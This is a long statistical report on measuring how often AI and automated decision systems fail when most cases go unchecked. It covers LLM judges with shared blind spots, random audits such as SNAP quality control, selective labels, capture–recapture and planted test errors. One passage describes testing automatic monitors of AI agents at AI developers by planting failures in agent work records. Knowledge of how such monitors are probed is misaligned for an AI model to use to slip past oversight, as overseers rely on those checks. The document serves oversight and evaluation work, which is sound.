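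The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, where 0 is no better than guessing. The correction divides by this number, so when it is near 0, a small error in it causes a large error in the result. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

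An insurer that compares this year's system with last year's is in the same position as Fiedler. It needs fresh human labels for the new system, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### When the judge and the system share blind spots

The best models are now fairly accurate judges on some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from a benchmark with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average accuracy was only 71% on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Even an 8% error rate is too high for a judge working alone if the system it judges fails 2% of the time.

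Adding more judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the benchmark, a majority vote of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, and on the safety pairs the vote was slightly less accurate than the average model. The models come from three different companies, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. By Hossain and colleagues' measure, the three judges provided as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges based on smaller open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

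*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same with a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. So a unanimous panel doesn't establish ground truth. Switching to a different kind of automatic judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

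Shared errors harm an audit most when they are between the judge and the system under review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. If an insurer's denial system and judge both misread the same coverage rule, the audit would count the resulting wrong decisions as correct.

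A random human check can correct this. Suppose the judge recognises only 18 of the 60 wrong denials in the sample and marks nothing else as wrong. The judge alone would estimate an error rate of 6%. On the checked cases, its rate is 14 points below the physicians' rate, so adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 6% + 14% = 20%. Prediction-powered inference remains unbiased however many blind spots the judge and the system share, provided the humans are right and the checked cases are chosen at random.

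The repair fails if humans check only the denials that the judge marked as wrong, because they would never see the other 42. It also fails if the physicians can see the judge's opinion and defer to it, or if they follow the same mistaken guideline as the system.

The same method could improve studies that already use model labels. Potts and Sudhof's models found failures in 63% of 100,000 chatbot conversations. Having people carefully label a few hundred of those conversations, chosen at random, would show how far off that figure is.

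### SNAP, a standing audit of food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people in the United States buy food, has run random audits for decades. Caseworkers and their computer systems make the decisions, and the published error rates don't separate out the use of AI. But the programme is a good guide to how a permanent audit works and how it can go wrong.

According to the anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2026), each month state agencies randomly select households that receive SNAP benefits. Reviewers spend much longer on each case than the original caseworker did, and often use data that the caseworker didn't have. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-reviews about half of them (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *SNAP Quality Control*).

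In June 2026, USDA (2026) put the SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33 (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*). A household that receives too much has little reason to complain, so a count of complaints would have missed most of this money.

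The rate covers only households that received benefits. A separate audit covers cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits, whether or not the household appealed, which makes it the closest public equivalent to the insurer's audit. In fiscal year 2024, 43.81% of these cases contained at least one error, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

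Many of those errors are late or unclear letters, so the 43.81% is not the share of people who wrongly lost benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that, in the previous year, the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. Reviewers lacked the information to judge another 2%.

The programme's weaknesses come mostly from how its results are used. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs. Wrong denials don't count towards that rate and carry no comparable penalty. Bergh and Rosenbaum, whose think tank opposes the new rule, argue that some states have already made benefits harder to get to reduce errors. A state could lower its payment error rate by refusing complicated cases. Utah had one of the lowest payment error rates in 2025, at 5.54%, but 67% of its denials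 and terminations in 2024 contained some error.

States also do the first review of their own work. Virginia's social services agency admitted to the US Department of Justice that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Louisiana's agency was the fifth state agency to settle similar allegations.

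Dropping cases can ruin an otherwise good sample. If the insurer's reviewers quietly removed 30 of the 60 wrong denials, they would find 30 errors in 270 files and report 11% instead of 20%. An audit report should therefore state how many sampled cases are missing and why. The USDA's inspector general concluded that the SNAP process had understated the error rate and recommended that federal staff or an outside party do the whole review. Data problems also stopped the USDA from publishing a national rate for fiscal year 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*.

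The definition of an error has changed too. Reviewers ignore discrepancies below a threshold, currently $58. Since 2022 they have counted certain paperwork faults even when the household received the right amount, such as, in FRAC's example, a landlord's form without a phone number. Part of any change in the error rate over the years may therefore come from changes in the counting rules.

Small samples also make the measured error rate imprecise. States review about 1,000 cases a year on average, according to *Key Takeaways* from the National Governors Association. If 13% of 1,000 cases were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way. The payment error rate counts dollars rather than cases, so its margin is harder to calculate but probably no smaller. New York's rate was 13.18%, which Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate could cost the state about $1.15 billion in fiscal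 year 2028. If the rate had been 0.15 points higher, at 13.33%, a special exemption would have delayed the charge by at least a year.

Medicare similarly audits a random sample of claims from its traditional programme. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, estimated that 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2025. That figure includes payments with too little documentation to establish whether they were right, so it is not the share that were actually wrong.

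### Cancers found between screenings

Sometimes the right answer becomes known later without anyone reviewing the case. A woman whose breast screening misses a cancer can't contest the result, because she doesn't know it is wrong. If the cancer later causes symptoms and doctors diagnose it, researchers can link the diagnosis to the earlier screening. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

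A Swedish trial used interval cancers to compare AI-supported mammography screening with the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each image and helped them detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

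HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, which was the trial's main aim. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to epocrates. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

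These percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the additional cancers probably grew so slowly that they would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. Similar cancers in the other group wouldn't count as missed, so that group's true sensitivity may have been lower than 73.8%. Some interval cancers were probably too small to see at screening, so not all were reading errors.

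Follow-up works only if the correct answer becomes known whatever the system decided, and if someone links it to the original output. An insurer could check how many patients returned to hospital within 90 days of a denial, but a return wouldn't prove that the denial was wrong, and many wrongly denied patients would never return. Follow-up is also slow. The Swedish results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, by which time many AI systems would have gone through several versions.

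Later outcomes can improve a random audit. If a hospital has radiologists re-read a random sample of clear mammograms and then follows the same women for two years, the later diagnoses will include cancers that the radiologists also missed. Other experts can then check whether those cancers were visible in the original images, giving the hospital evidence about its reviewers' sensitivity.

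## Estimating the failure rate without a random audit

A random audit requires access to the files, which people who want to know a system's failure rate often don't have. A patients' group may see only the appeal figures an insurer publishes. A clinic may have deleted the drafts an auditor needs. When a judge keeps someone in jail because a risk tool rated them dangerous, no file can show whether they would have come back to court.

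Without a random audit, the only checked cases are those that somebody reviewed for another reason, such as an appeal. Any single estimate of the whole system's failure rate then depends on an assumption about how the unchecked cases differ from the checked ones. Stronger assumptions give more precise estimates, but these can be badly wrong if the assumptions are false.

### Bounds

In the insurer example, patients appealed 1,000 of 10,000 denials, and reviewers overturned 800. Suppose the reviewers decided every appeal correctly. If all 9,000 unappealed denials were right, the failure rate is 800 out of 10,000, or 8%. If all 9,000 were wrong, it is 9,800 out of 10,000, or 98%. In general:

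lowest possible rate = wrong cases found / all cases

highest possible rate = (wrong cases found + unchecked cases) / all cases

The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The width of the range always equals the share of cases that nobody checked, which is 90% here. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. With 10 million denials and the same proportions, it would still be 8% to 98%.

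Such a wide range is mainly useful for judging other people's claims. An insurer that reported a failure rate of 5% would contradict its own appeal records. For the Greek camera fines, the drivers' objections put the failure rate between 2% and 85%.

The insurer's range narrows if we make the defensible assumption that patients and doctors mostly appeal the denials that look wrong. Unappealed denials should then be wrong no more often than appealed ones, so at most 80% of the 9,000 unappealed denials would be wrong. That lowers the upper limit on the error rate for all denials from 98% to 80%.

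Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, made the same assumption about coronavirus tests, that untested people were infected no more often than tested ones. This was plausible because Illinois mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in the state had taken a test, so without assumptions the range for the infection rate was more than 99 percentage points wide. With this assumption, the range was 0.1% to 51.7%.

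Much of the remaining width came from errors in the tests. Manski and Molinari allowed for up to 40% of people with negative results being infected, which also raised the upper limit for untested people. With perfect tests, their figures imply an upper limit of about 20%. Wrongly upheld denials would widen the insurer's range in the same way. If up to 40% of the 200 upheld denials were wrong, up to 88% of appealed denials could be wrong, and the failure rate for all denials could be just as high.

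The assumption can also be false. In the earlier example of patients with relatives and stroke patients on their own, 33% of appealed denials were wrong, but 40% of all denials were. Applying the assumption to each group separately fixes this. Patients with relatives won 30% of their appeals and stroke patients won 60%, so with 500 denials in each group, the upper limit is 45%, above the true 40%. This works only if the insurer records which patients have help.

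A further step is to assume a limit on how much the two groups of cases differ. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls such limits bounded-variation assumptions and notes that their credibility depends on the context. An insurer might base the limit on an audit from an earlier year.

| Assumption about unappealed denials | Share of them wrong | Failure rate for all denials |
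|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 8% to 98% |
| Wrong no more often than appealed ones | 0% to 80% | 8% to 80% |
| Wrong 40 to 70 points less often than appealed ones | 10% to 40% | 17% to 44% |

The random audit put the failure rate at 26%, which is inside all three ranges.

### Using transcripts of the unchecked cases

Even when nobody has checked a case, the operator may have a record of it that a language model can read. Suppose 1,000 customers talk to a support chatbot and 200 leave a rating, half of them bad. Without assumptions about the 800 who left no rating, the share of dissatisfied customers could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

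The operator has a model read all 1,000 transcripts and flag those in which the problem looks unresolved. The model flags 80% of the conversations that customers rated badly, 20% of those they rated well, and 32% of the 800 without a rating. If it performs the same way on unrated conversations, their bad share must satisfy:

0.8 × bad share + 0.2 × (1 − bad share) = 0.32

The estimated failure rate among customers who left no rating is 20%, or 160 customers. Adding the 100 customers who left bad ratings brings the rate to 26% of all customers, compared with 50% of those who left a rating. This is the same calculation as Rogan and Gladen's correction, with the ratings used as the known answers.

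*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) extends this to ratings with many levels, where a rough flag gives a range rather than one number. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, the model's readings made the ranges about 89% narrower. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but among customers who would give the same rating, its reading must not be related to whether they actually leave one.

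No one can test this assumption with the operator's data alone, and it could easily fail. A customer who writes furious messages may be more likely to leave a rating than an equally dissatisfied but polite one, and the model may also be more likely to flag that customer's conversation. The model would then miss more of the unrated failures than the calculation allows for, and the estimate would be too low. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong suggest asking the model about the service, such as whether the answer was correct, rather than about the customer. They also show how to calculate how much the range widens as the assumption weakens.

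### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail decisions to illustrate the difficulty. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether they will come back to court. That prediction can be checked only if the judge releases the defendant. Labels are selective when the correct answer becomes known only for cases that an earlier decision picked out.

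Courts can observe reoffending only among people they released. If a risk tool rates a harmless person as dangerous and the judge follows the rating and detains them, the court can't find out whether they would have reoffended, so the error stays hidden. The opposite error, a low rating for someone who is released and reoffends, is recorded. A court that counted only recorded errors would conclude that its tool was too lenient, and might make it stricter.

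A random audit of the files wouldn't solve this, because the missing outcomes never happened. To observe such outcomes, courts would have to release some defendants at random, which few would consider. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) summarises the general problem as evaluation data being "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

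Lenders have the same difficulty, because they can't observe whether the applicants they turned down would have defaulted. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two common responses. Some lenders evaluate a credit model only on accepted applicants, which Coston and colleagues warn can be highly misleading. Others use "reject inference", which fills in outcomes for rejected applicants by extrapolating from accepted ones.

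A lender that also retrains its model only on accepted applicants can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) that one round of such retraining can move a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if the applicants never change. Their proof uses an extreme example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within limits like those in the table above.

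### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers call an older form of this problem verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mostly to patients whose earlier test results were worrying, so a study of only the patients who got the definitive test misjudges how accurate the earlier test was.

Suppose a hospital's AI reads 10,000 scans, flags 1,000 patients and clears 9,000. Doctors give the definitive test to 800 of the flagged patients but only 450 of the cleared ones.

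| | Flagged by the AI | Cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Patients who had the definitive test | 800 | 450 |
| Tested patients with the disease | 480 (60%) | 18 (4%) |
| Estimated number with the disease in the whole group | 600 | 360 |

Among the tested patients, the AI flagged 480 of the 498 who had the disease, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the disease rate among each group's tested patients to the whole group, as in the last row. With this correction, the AI flagged 600 of 960 people with the disease, a sensitivity of only 62.5%.

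The overall error rate changes in the other direction. Among tested patients, the AI was wrong in 338 of 1,250 cases (320 false alarms and 18 missed cases), or 27%. After the correction, it was wrong in 760 of 10,000 cases (400 false alarms and 360 missed cases), or 7.6%. Counting only tested patients therefore greatly overstates the overall error rate and leaves out most of the cases the AI missed.

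The correction weights the tested patients, as in the random audit. Each tested patient in the flagged group counts as 1.25 patients, and each one in the cleared group counts as 20. But here doctors chose whom to test, instead of a computer drawing patients at random.

This method therefore requires that whether a case gets checked depend only on recorded facts. In this example, the only recorded fact is the AI's result. Analysts can add others, such as age and symptoms, by splitting the table into more groups. But if doctors tested cleared patients who looked pale or sounded frightened, without recording it, the tested patients probably had the disease more often than the rest. If only 1% of the untested cleared patients had the disease, the AI missed about 104 cases instead of 360, and its sensitivity was about 85%.

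If the correction used no recorded facts about the insurer's denials, it would give a failure rate of 80%, because it would treat the 1,000 appealed denials as typical of all 10,000. Splitting the denials by service, reason and region would help only if those facts explained why some patients appealed and others didn't.

The correction also requires that people check at least some cases of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so courts can't learn how they would have behaved. The paper also studies a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate and almost never investigate some kinds. *Identification and Inference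 for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses both of the correction's conditions to get a single estimate, and gives only bounds where a decision-maker also saw unrecorded facts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' judgement as correct when they nearly always agree. That may be reasonable for training a model, as they intended, but it would be a bad way to measure hidden errors, because a mistake that every call worker makes would count as correct.

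### Heart tracings in tested and untested patients

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that results from checked cases can be badly misleading. They trained three AI models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would have a stent or bypass operation within 10 days. The training data came from emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for catheterization, an invasive procedure that can confirm a blocked artery.

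Schubert and colleagues measured the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In catheterized patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. In patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the models' AUCs for predicting death and other major heart problems within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients who had these outcomes tended to get lower risk scores than patients who didn't.

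Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to information that doctors have but the models lack. Doctors usually catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterized patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease, so the models learn to treat it as a warning, even though it is mostly a good sign in everyone else.

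In a simulation, weighting the cases by the ECG information alone, as a Begg–Greenes correction would, did not prevent the reversal. Weighting them by their true chance of being tested did prevent it, but that required the information the models did not have.

The two sets of scores measure different outcomes, which could explain part of the drop. Untested patients can also have heart problems within 30 days for reasons other than a missed arterial blockage. But models trained on a Chinese dataset to recognise heart attacks scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same untested patients. An ECG evidently contains useful information about these patients' risk, and the three models had learned the relationship backwards.

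A hospital that evaluated those models only on catheterized patients would have seen no sign of this. The data included 2,437 visits with catheterization and 65,854 without either test.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

People who make the same kind of decision rarely check the same share of cases. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict ones would have detained, so researchers can observe outcomes that they would otherwise miss.

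Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction from this. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants.

1. The strict judge releases 700, and 84 of them miss their court date.
2. The lenient judge releases 900, so the court knows what happened to all 900.
3. An analyst ranks those 900 by a risk tool's score and removes the 200 riskiest, leaving 700.
4. Of the remaining 700, 63 missed their court date.

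At the same release rate, the tool's choices lead to 63 missed court dates and the strict judge's to 84. The analyst didn't have to guess how any detained defendant would have behaved. But the calculation leaves the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants in jail, so it doesn't test what the tool would have done with them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2018 study of bail and found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

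Contraction compares a tool with a person, but the variation it relies on can also help to estimate a failure rate. Suppose an insurer assigns denials at random to three supervisors, who each choose which ones to send to a physician for full review.

| Supervisor | Denials sent for review | Wrong denials found, as a share of all denials | Range for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 10% | 10% to 90% |
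| Ben | 50% | 17% | 17% to 67% |
| Cleo | 80% | 20% | 20% to 40% |

The last column uses the no-assumption bounds. Because the three caseloads are alike, the true rate must lie within all three ranges, so it is between 20% and 40%. Both limits here come from the most thorough supervisor's range.

Cleo sent 30 percentage points more of her denials for review than Ben did and found 3 points more errors, so about 10% of the extra reviews found an error. Assuming that at most 10% of the denials Cleo didn't send were wrong narrows the range for the failure rate further, to between 20% and 22%. This assumption is plausible if supervisors send the most suspicious denials first.

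Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used New York City's near-random assignment of judges to estimate defendants' average risk of misconduct before trial. They could have measured this average directly if a judge had released everyone. Because none did, they had to extrapolate from the lenient judges.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out when such comparisons can give an exact answer. Economists would call the assigned supervisor an instrumental variable because it changes whether a case gets checked but has no other connection with the correct answer. With two supervisors, the exact formula is the difference in errors found divided by the difference in cases checked. For Ben and Cleo, that is 3 divided by 30, or 10%.

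But Cleo has already found errors in 20% of her denials, so 10% can't be right. The formula assumes that the extra cases one supervisor checks are wrong as often as cases in general, which isn't true when supervisors start with the most suspicious ones. Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumptions behind the exact answer too strong, and derive bounds that apply when those assumptions fail.

Several things can spoil even the bounds:

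- Assignment may not be random. If Cleo handles all the complicated denials, her errors say little about Ben's.
- The decision-maker may affect how well someone checks each case. A physician who receives four times as many files from Cleo as from Ana may read each one less carefully.
- The decision-makers may all have the same habits. If no supervisor ever questions denials of wheelchairs, comparing supervisors won't reveal errors in them.

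An insurer can partly test whether cases were assigned randomly by comparing recorded facts, such as patients' ages and diagnoses, across caseloads. If it replaces its supervisors with a single automatic rule for choosing cases, the variation in strictness disappears, unless it makes the rule stricter for a randomly chosen share of the denials.

Where no such assignment exists, economists sometimes model the checking and the outcome together, following James Heckman's work in the 1970s. These models allow unrecorded facts to affect both, but the answer depends on the equations being right. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, don't assume a particular statistical distribution for the unrecorded facts. They still have to assume that those facts are independent of the recorded ones, which is doubtful if, say, older patients are more likely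 to have nobody to help them appeal.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. They might mark 100 fish, put them back, and later catch 50, of which 10 have marks. A fifth of the new catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which would put the total at about 500.

An operator with two separate feedback channels can count errors in the same way:

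estimated errors = errors found by channel A × errors found by channel B / errors found by both

Suppose the insurer's appeals reveal 800 wrong denials, complaints to a state regulator reveal 260, and 80 are in both groups. Appeals then revealed 80 of the 260 errors found through complaints, or 31%. If appeals revealed 31% of all errors, the total is 800 × 260 / 80 = 2,600, or 26% of the 10,000 denials. The two channels together revealed 980 errors, so about 1,620 are in neither.

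The formula is accurate only if errors found by one channel are as likely as any other error to reach the second. In practice, the channels often find the same errors. An obviously wrong denial of an expensive operation may lead to both an appeal and a complaint, and so may any denial that a patient's relative is determined to contest. If 130 errors appear in both channels instead of 80, the estimate falls to 800 × 260 / 130 = 1,600, even if the true number is still 2,600.

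The usual confidence interval does not show this. It runs from about 2,150 to 3,050 with 80 shared errors and from about 1,420 to 1,780 with 130, so the wrong estimate looks more precise than the right one.

The opposite problem is also likely with complaints, because a patient who wins an appeal has little reason to complain to the regulator. If that cuts the overlap to 40, the estimate doubles to 5,200. Poor record matching has a similar effect, because a misspelled name can make one error look like two. If clerks fail to match 20 of the 80 shared errors, the estimate rises to about 3,470. Mistaken complaints also push the estimate up, so someone has to confirm that each reported error is real.

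The estimate leaves out errors that have no chance of reaching either channel. Suppose another 1,000 patients received wrong denials with explanations so convincing that neither they nor their doctors suspected anything. None of those denials would lead to an appeal or a complaint, so the estimate would stay at 2,600 when the true number was 3,600. The method is therefore poorly suited to errors that people believe, such as a chatbot's plausible false answers, if both channels depend on users noticing the error.

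A third channel lets analysts estimate how far pairs of channels overlap beyond chance, but it can't reveal errors invisible to all three. It is better to choose channels that work differently, such as appeals and a hospital's own review of its denied claims. If one channel is a random sample that reviewers check against ground truth, the sampling makes it independent of the others, and the method becomes a random audit.

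### Choosing a method

A random sample, even of only 100 files, is the best check on all of these methods. If no one can draw one, the choice of method depends mainly on what data exist.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Likely bias | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds alone | Total cases, cases checked, errors found | The checks were right | Little, but the range is wide | Have someone repeat a few of the checks |
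| Bounds with a limit on unchecked cases | The same, preferably by group | Unchecked cases are wrong no more often than checked ones | Upper limit too low if people with wrong decisions lack help | Apply it within groups and look for groups that rarely object |
| Model readings of every case | Transcripts or files for all cases | The model reads checked and unchecked cases equally well | Too low if obvious errors surface more often | Relax the assumption and see how fast the range widens |
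| Begg–Greenes correction | Recorded facts about all cases | Checking depends only on those facts, and every kind of case gets some checks | Too high if people check the cases that look worst | Add more recorded facts and see whether the estimate moves |
| Joint model of checking and errors | Detailed recorded facts about all cases | The equations are right | Either direction | Try other equations |
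| Comparison of decision-makers | Who handled each case, and how many they checked | Near-random assignment and equally careful checks | Either direction | Compare the recorded facts of each caseload |
| Capture–recapture | Two or more channels with records that can be matched | The channels find errors independently | Too low if they find the same errors, too high if one replaces the other | Repeat it within groups, or add a third channel |

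## Testing the detection process and watching for change over time

Capture–recapture gives inaccurate estimates when two channels tend to find the same errors. An operator can avoid this by supplying one set of errors itself, much as a biologist marks fish. These planted errors are known mistakes inserted to test whether the process detects them.

Suppose a company's reviewers check AI-drafted letters before they go out. Over a year, a tester slips 200 mistakes into the drafts and withdraws any that the reviewers miss. The reviewers catch 70 of them (35%), along with 420 natural errors, meaning mistakes the AI made itself. If they notice both kinds equally often, then:

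estimated natural errors = natural errors caught / share of planted errors caught

That gives 420 / 0.35 = 1,200 natural errors, of which 780 went undetected. With only 200 planted errors, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 1,000 to 1,500.

The 420 also have to be real mistakes. If a fifth were correct sentences that a reviewer misread, the estimate would fall to 960. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker of scientific papers for both false alarms and missed mistakes. People reviewed everything the checker had flagged in 60 published papers, and the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many it would find.

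It helps to plant errors before the first check and follow them through every later one. Suppose software flags 120 of the 200 planted errors. The reviewers see only flagged letters, and they confirm 70 of the errors and dismiss 50. The software missed the other 80, so even perfect reviewers could have caught only 120.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such an end-to-end test for AI developers, whose staff review only a tiny part of what their AI agents do. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. No one has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

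A tester should also count how many of the caught errors the reviewers log. If the letter reviewers corrected all 70 mistakes they caught but logged only 10, they noticed 35% of the planted errors, while the surfacing rate was 5%.

### Whether planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. People who invent mistakes usually make them too obvious, so reviewers catch a larger share of the planted errors, and the estimate of missed errors is too low. If the reviewers above caught only 25% of natural errors, the AI made 1,680 of them and the reviewers missed 1,260.

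Large errors are easier to catch than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost all the AI systems it tested on reviewing scientific papers caught more errors as the errors went from subtle to blatant.

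The type of mistake also affects how often it is caught. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined naturally occurring false alarms by an AI reading mammograms. A second reader corrected 29 of 46 false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits (63%), but only 9 of 42 about benign masses (21%). In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions.

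The tester should therefore calculate a separate estimate for each type of error. Suppose the 200 planted mistakes were 100 wrong numbers and 100 omissions, and reviewers caught 60 of the wrong numbers and 10 of the omissions. If the 420 natural errors they caught were 300 wrong numbers and 120 omissions, there were about 500 wrong numbers and 1,200 omissions in all. The total is about 1,700 errors, 500 more than the pooled estimate of 1,200.

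Planted errors can also be too hard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on notes other AI tools had written from medical consultations. They deliberately removed facts from some notes, then ran the checkers on notes from commercial products in which an AI panel had confirmed real omissions.

| AI checker | Notes with planted omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged in that test | Notes with real omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged in that test |
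|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Automatically improved instructions | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The checkers flagged far more notes with real omissions than with planted ones. They also flagged more clean notes, so part of the increase came from flagging more notes overall. The real omissions were ones that AI models had already found, which probably excluded the hardest to spot. For both reasons, it would be risky to conclude that real omissions are generally easier to spot.

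Planting an error cleanly takes work. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most failures, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. A second person should therefore check each planted error before anyone uses it.

Random audits are probably the best source of realistic mistakes. For example, an insurer can copy the errors its auditors found in unappealed denials and plant them in other files. Errors from complaints are less useful because somebody has already noticed them.

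### False weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer reports it. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US regulators similarly require clinical laboratories to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

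Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where officers caught 88% of the false threats. They asked 51 officers to rate how realistic 600 of the images looked. The sample included extra images that officers had missed, and after correcting for this, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share that looked unrealistic was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for images with bags.

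Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how often officers would catch real weapons. Even if officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others (54 out of every 66), so the unrealistic images can explain only part of the 88%. But real attackers may hide weapons better than any picture in the software's library, and nobody can measure that from these data.

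The hit rate is more useful for comparing officers. Those who catch more false threats also tend to do better on a separate certification test.

False threats also change how officers work. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and one purpose of the system is to make targets less rare. So the 88% applies to a checkpoint with the system switched on. A hospital that planted errors for a month and then stopped couldn't assume that its staff would stay as alert.

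*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar effect in an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial drafts by looking up one line at a time, and it checked more when told to expect a higher error rate. It caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Planted errors should therefore be rare enough that reviewers have no reason to change their habits.

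### Clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

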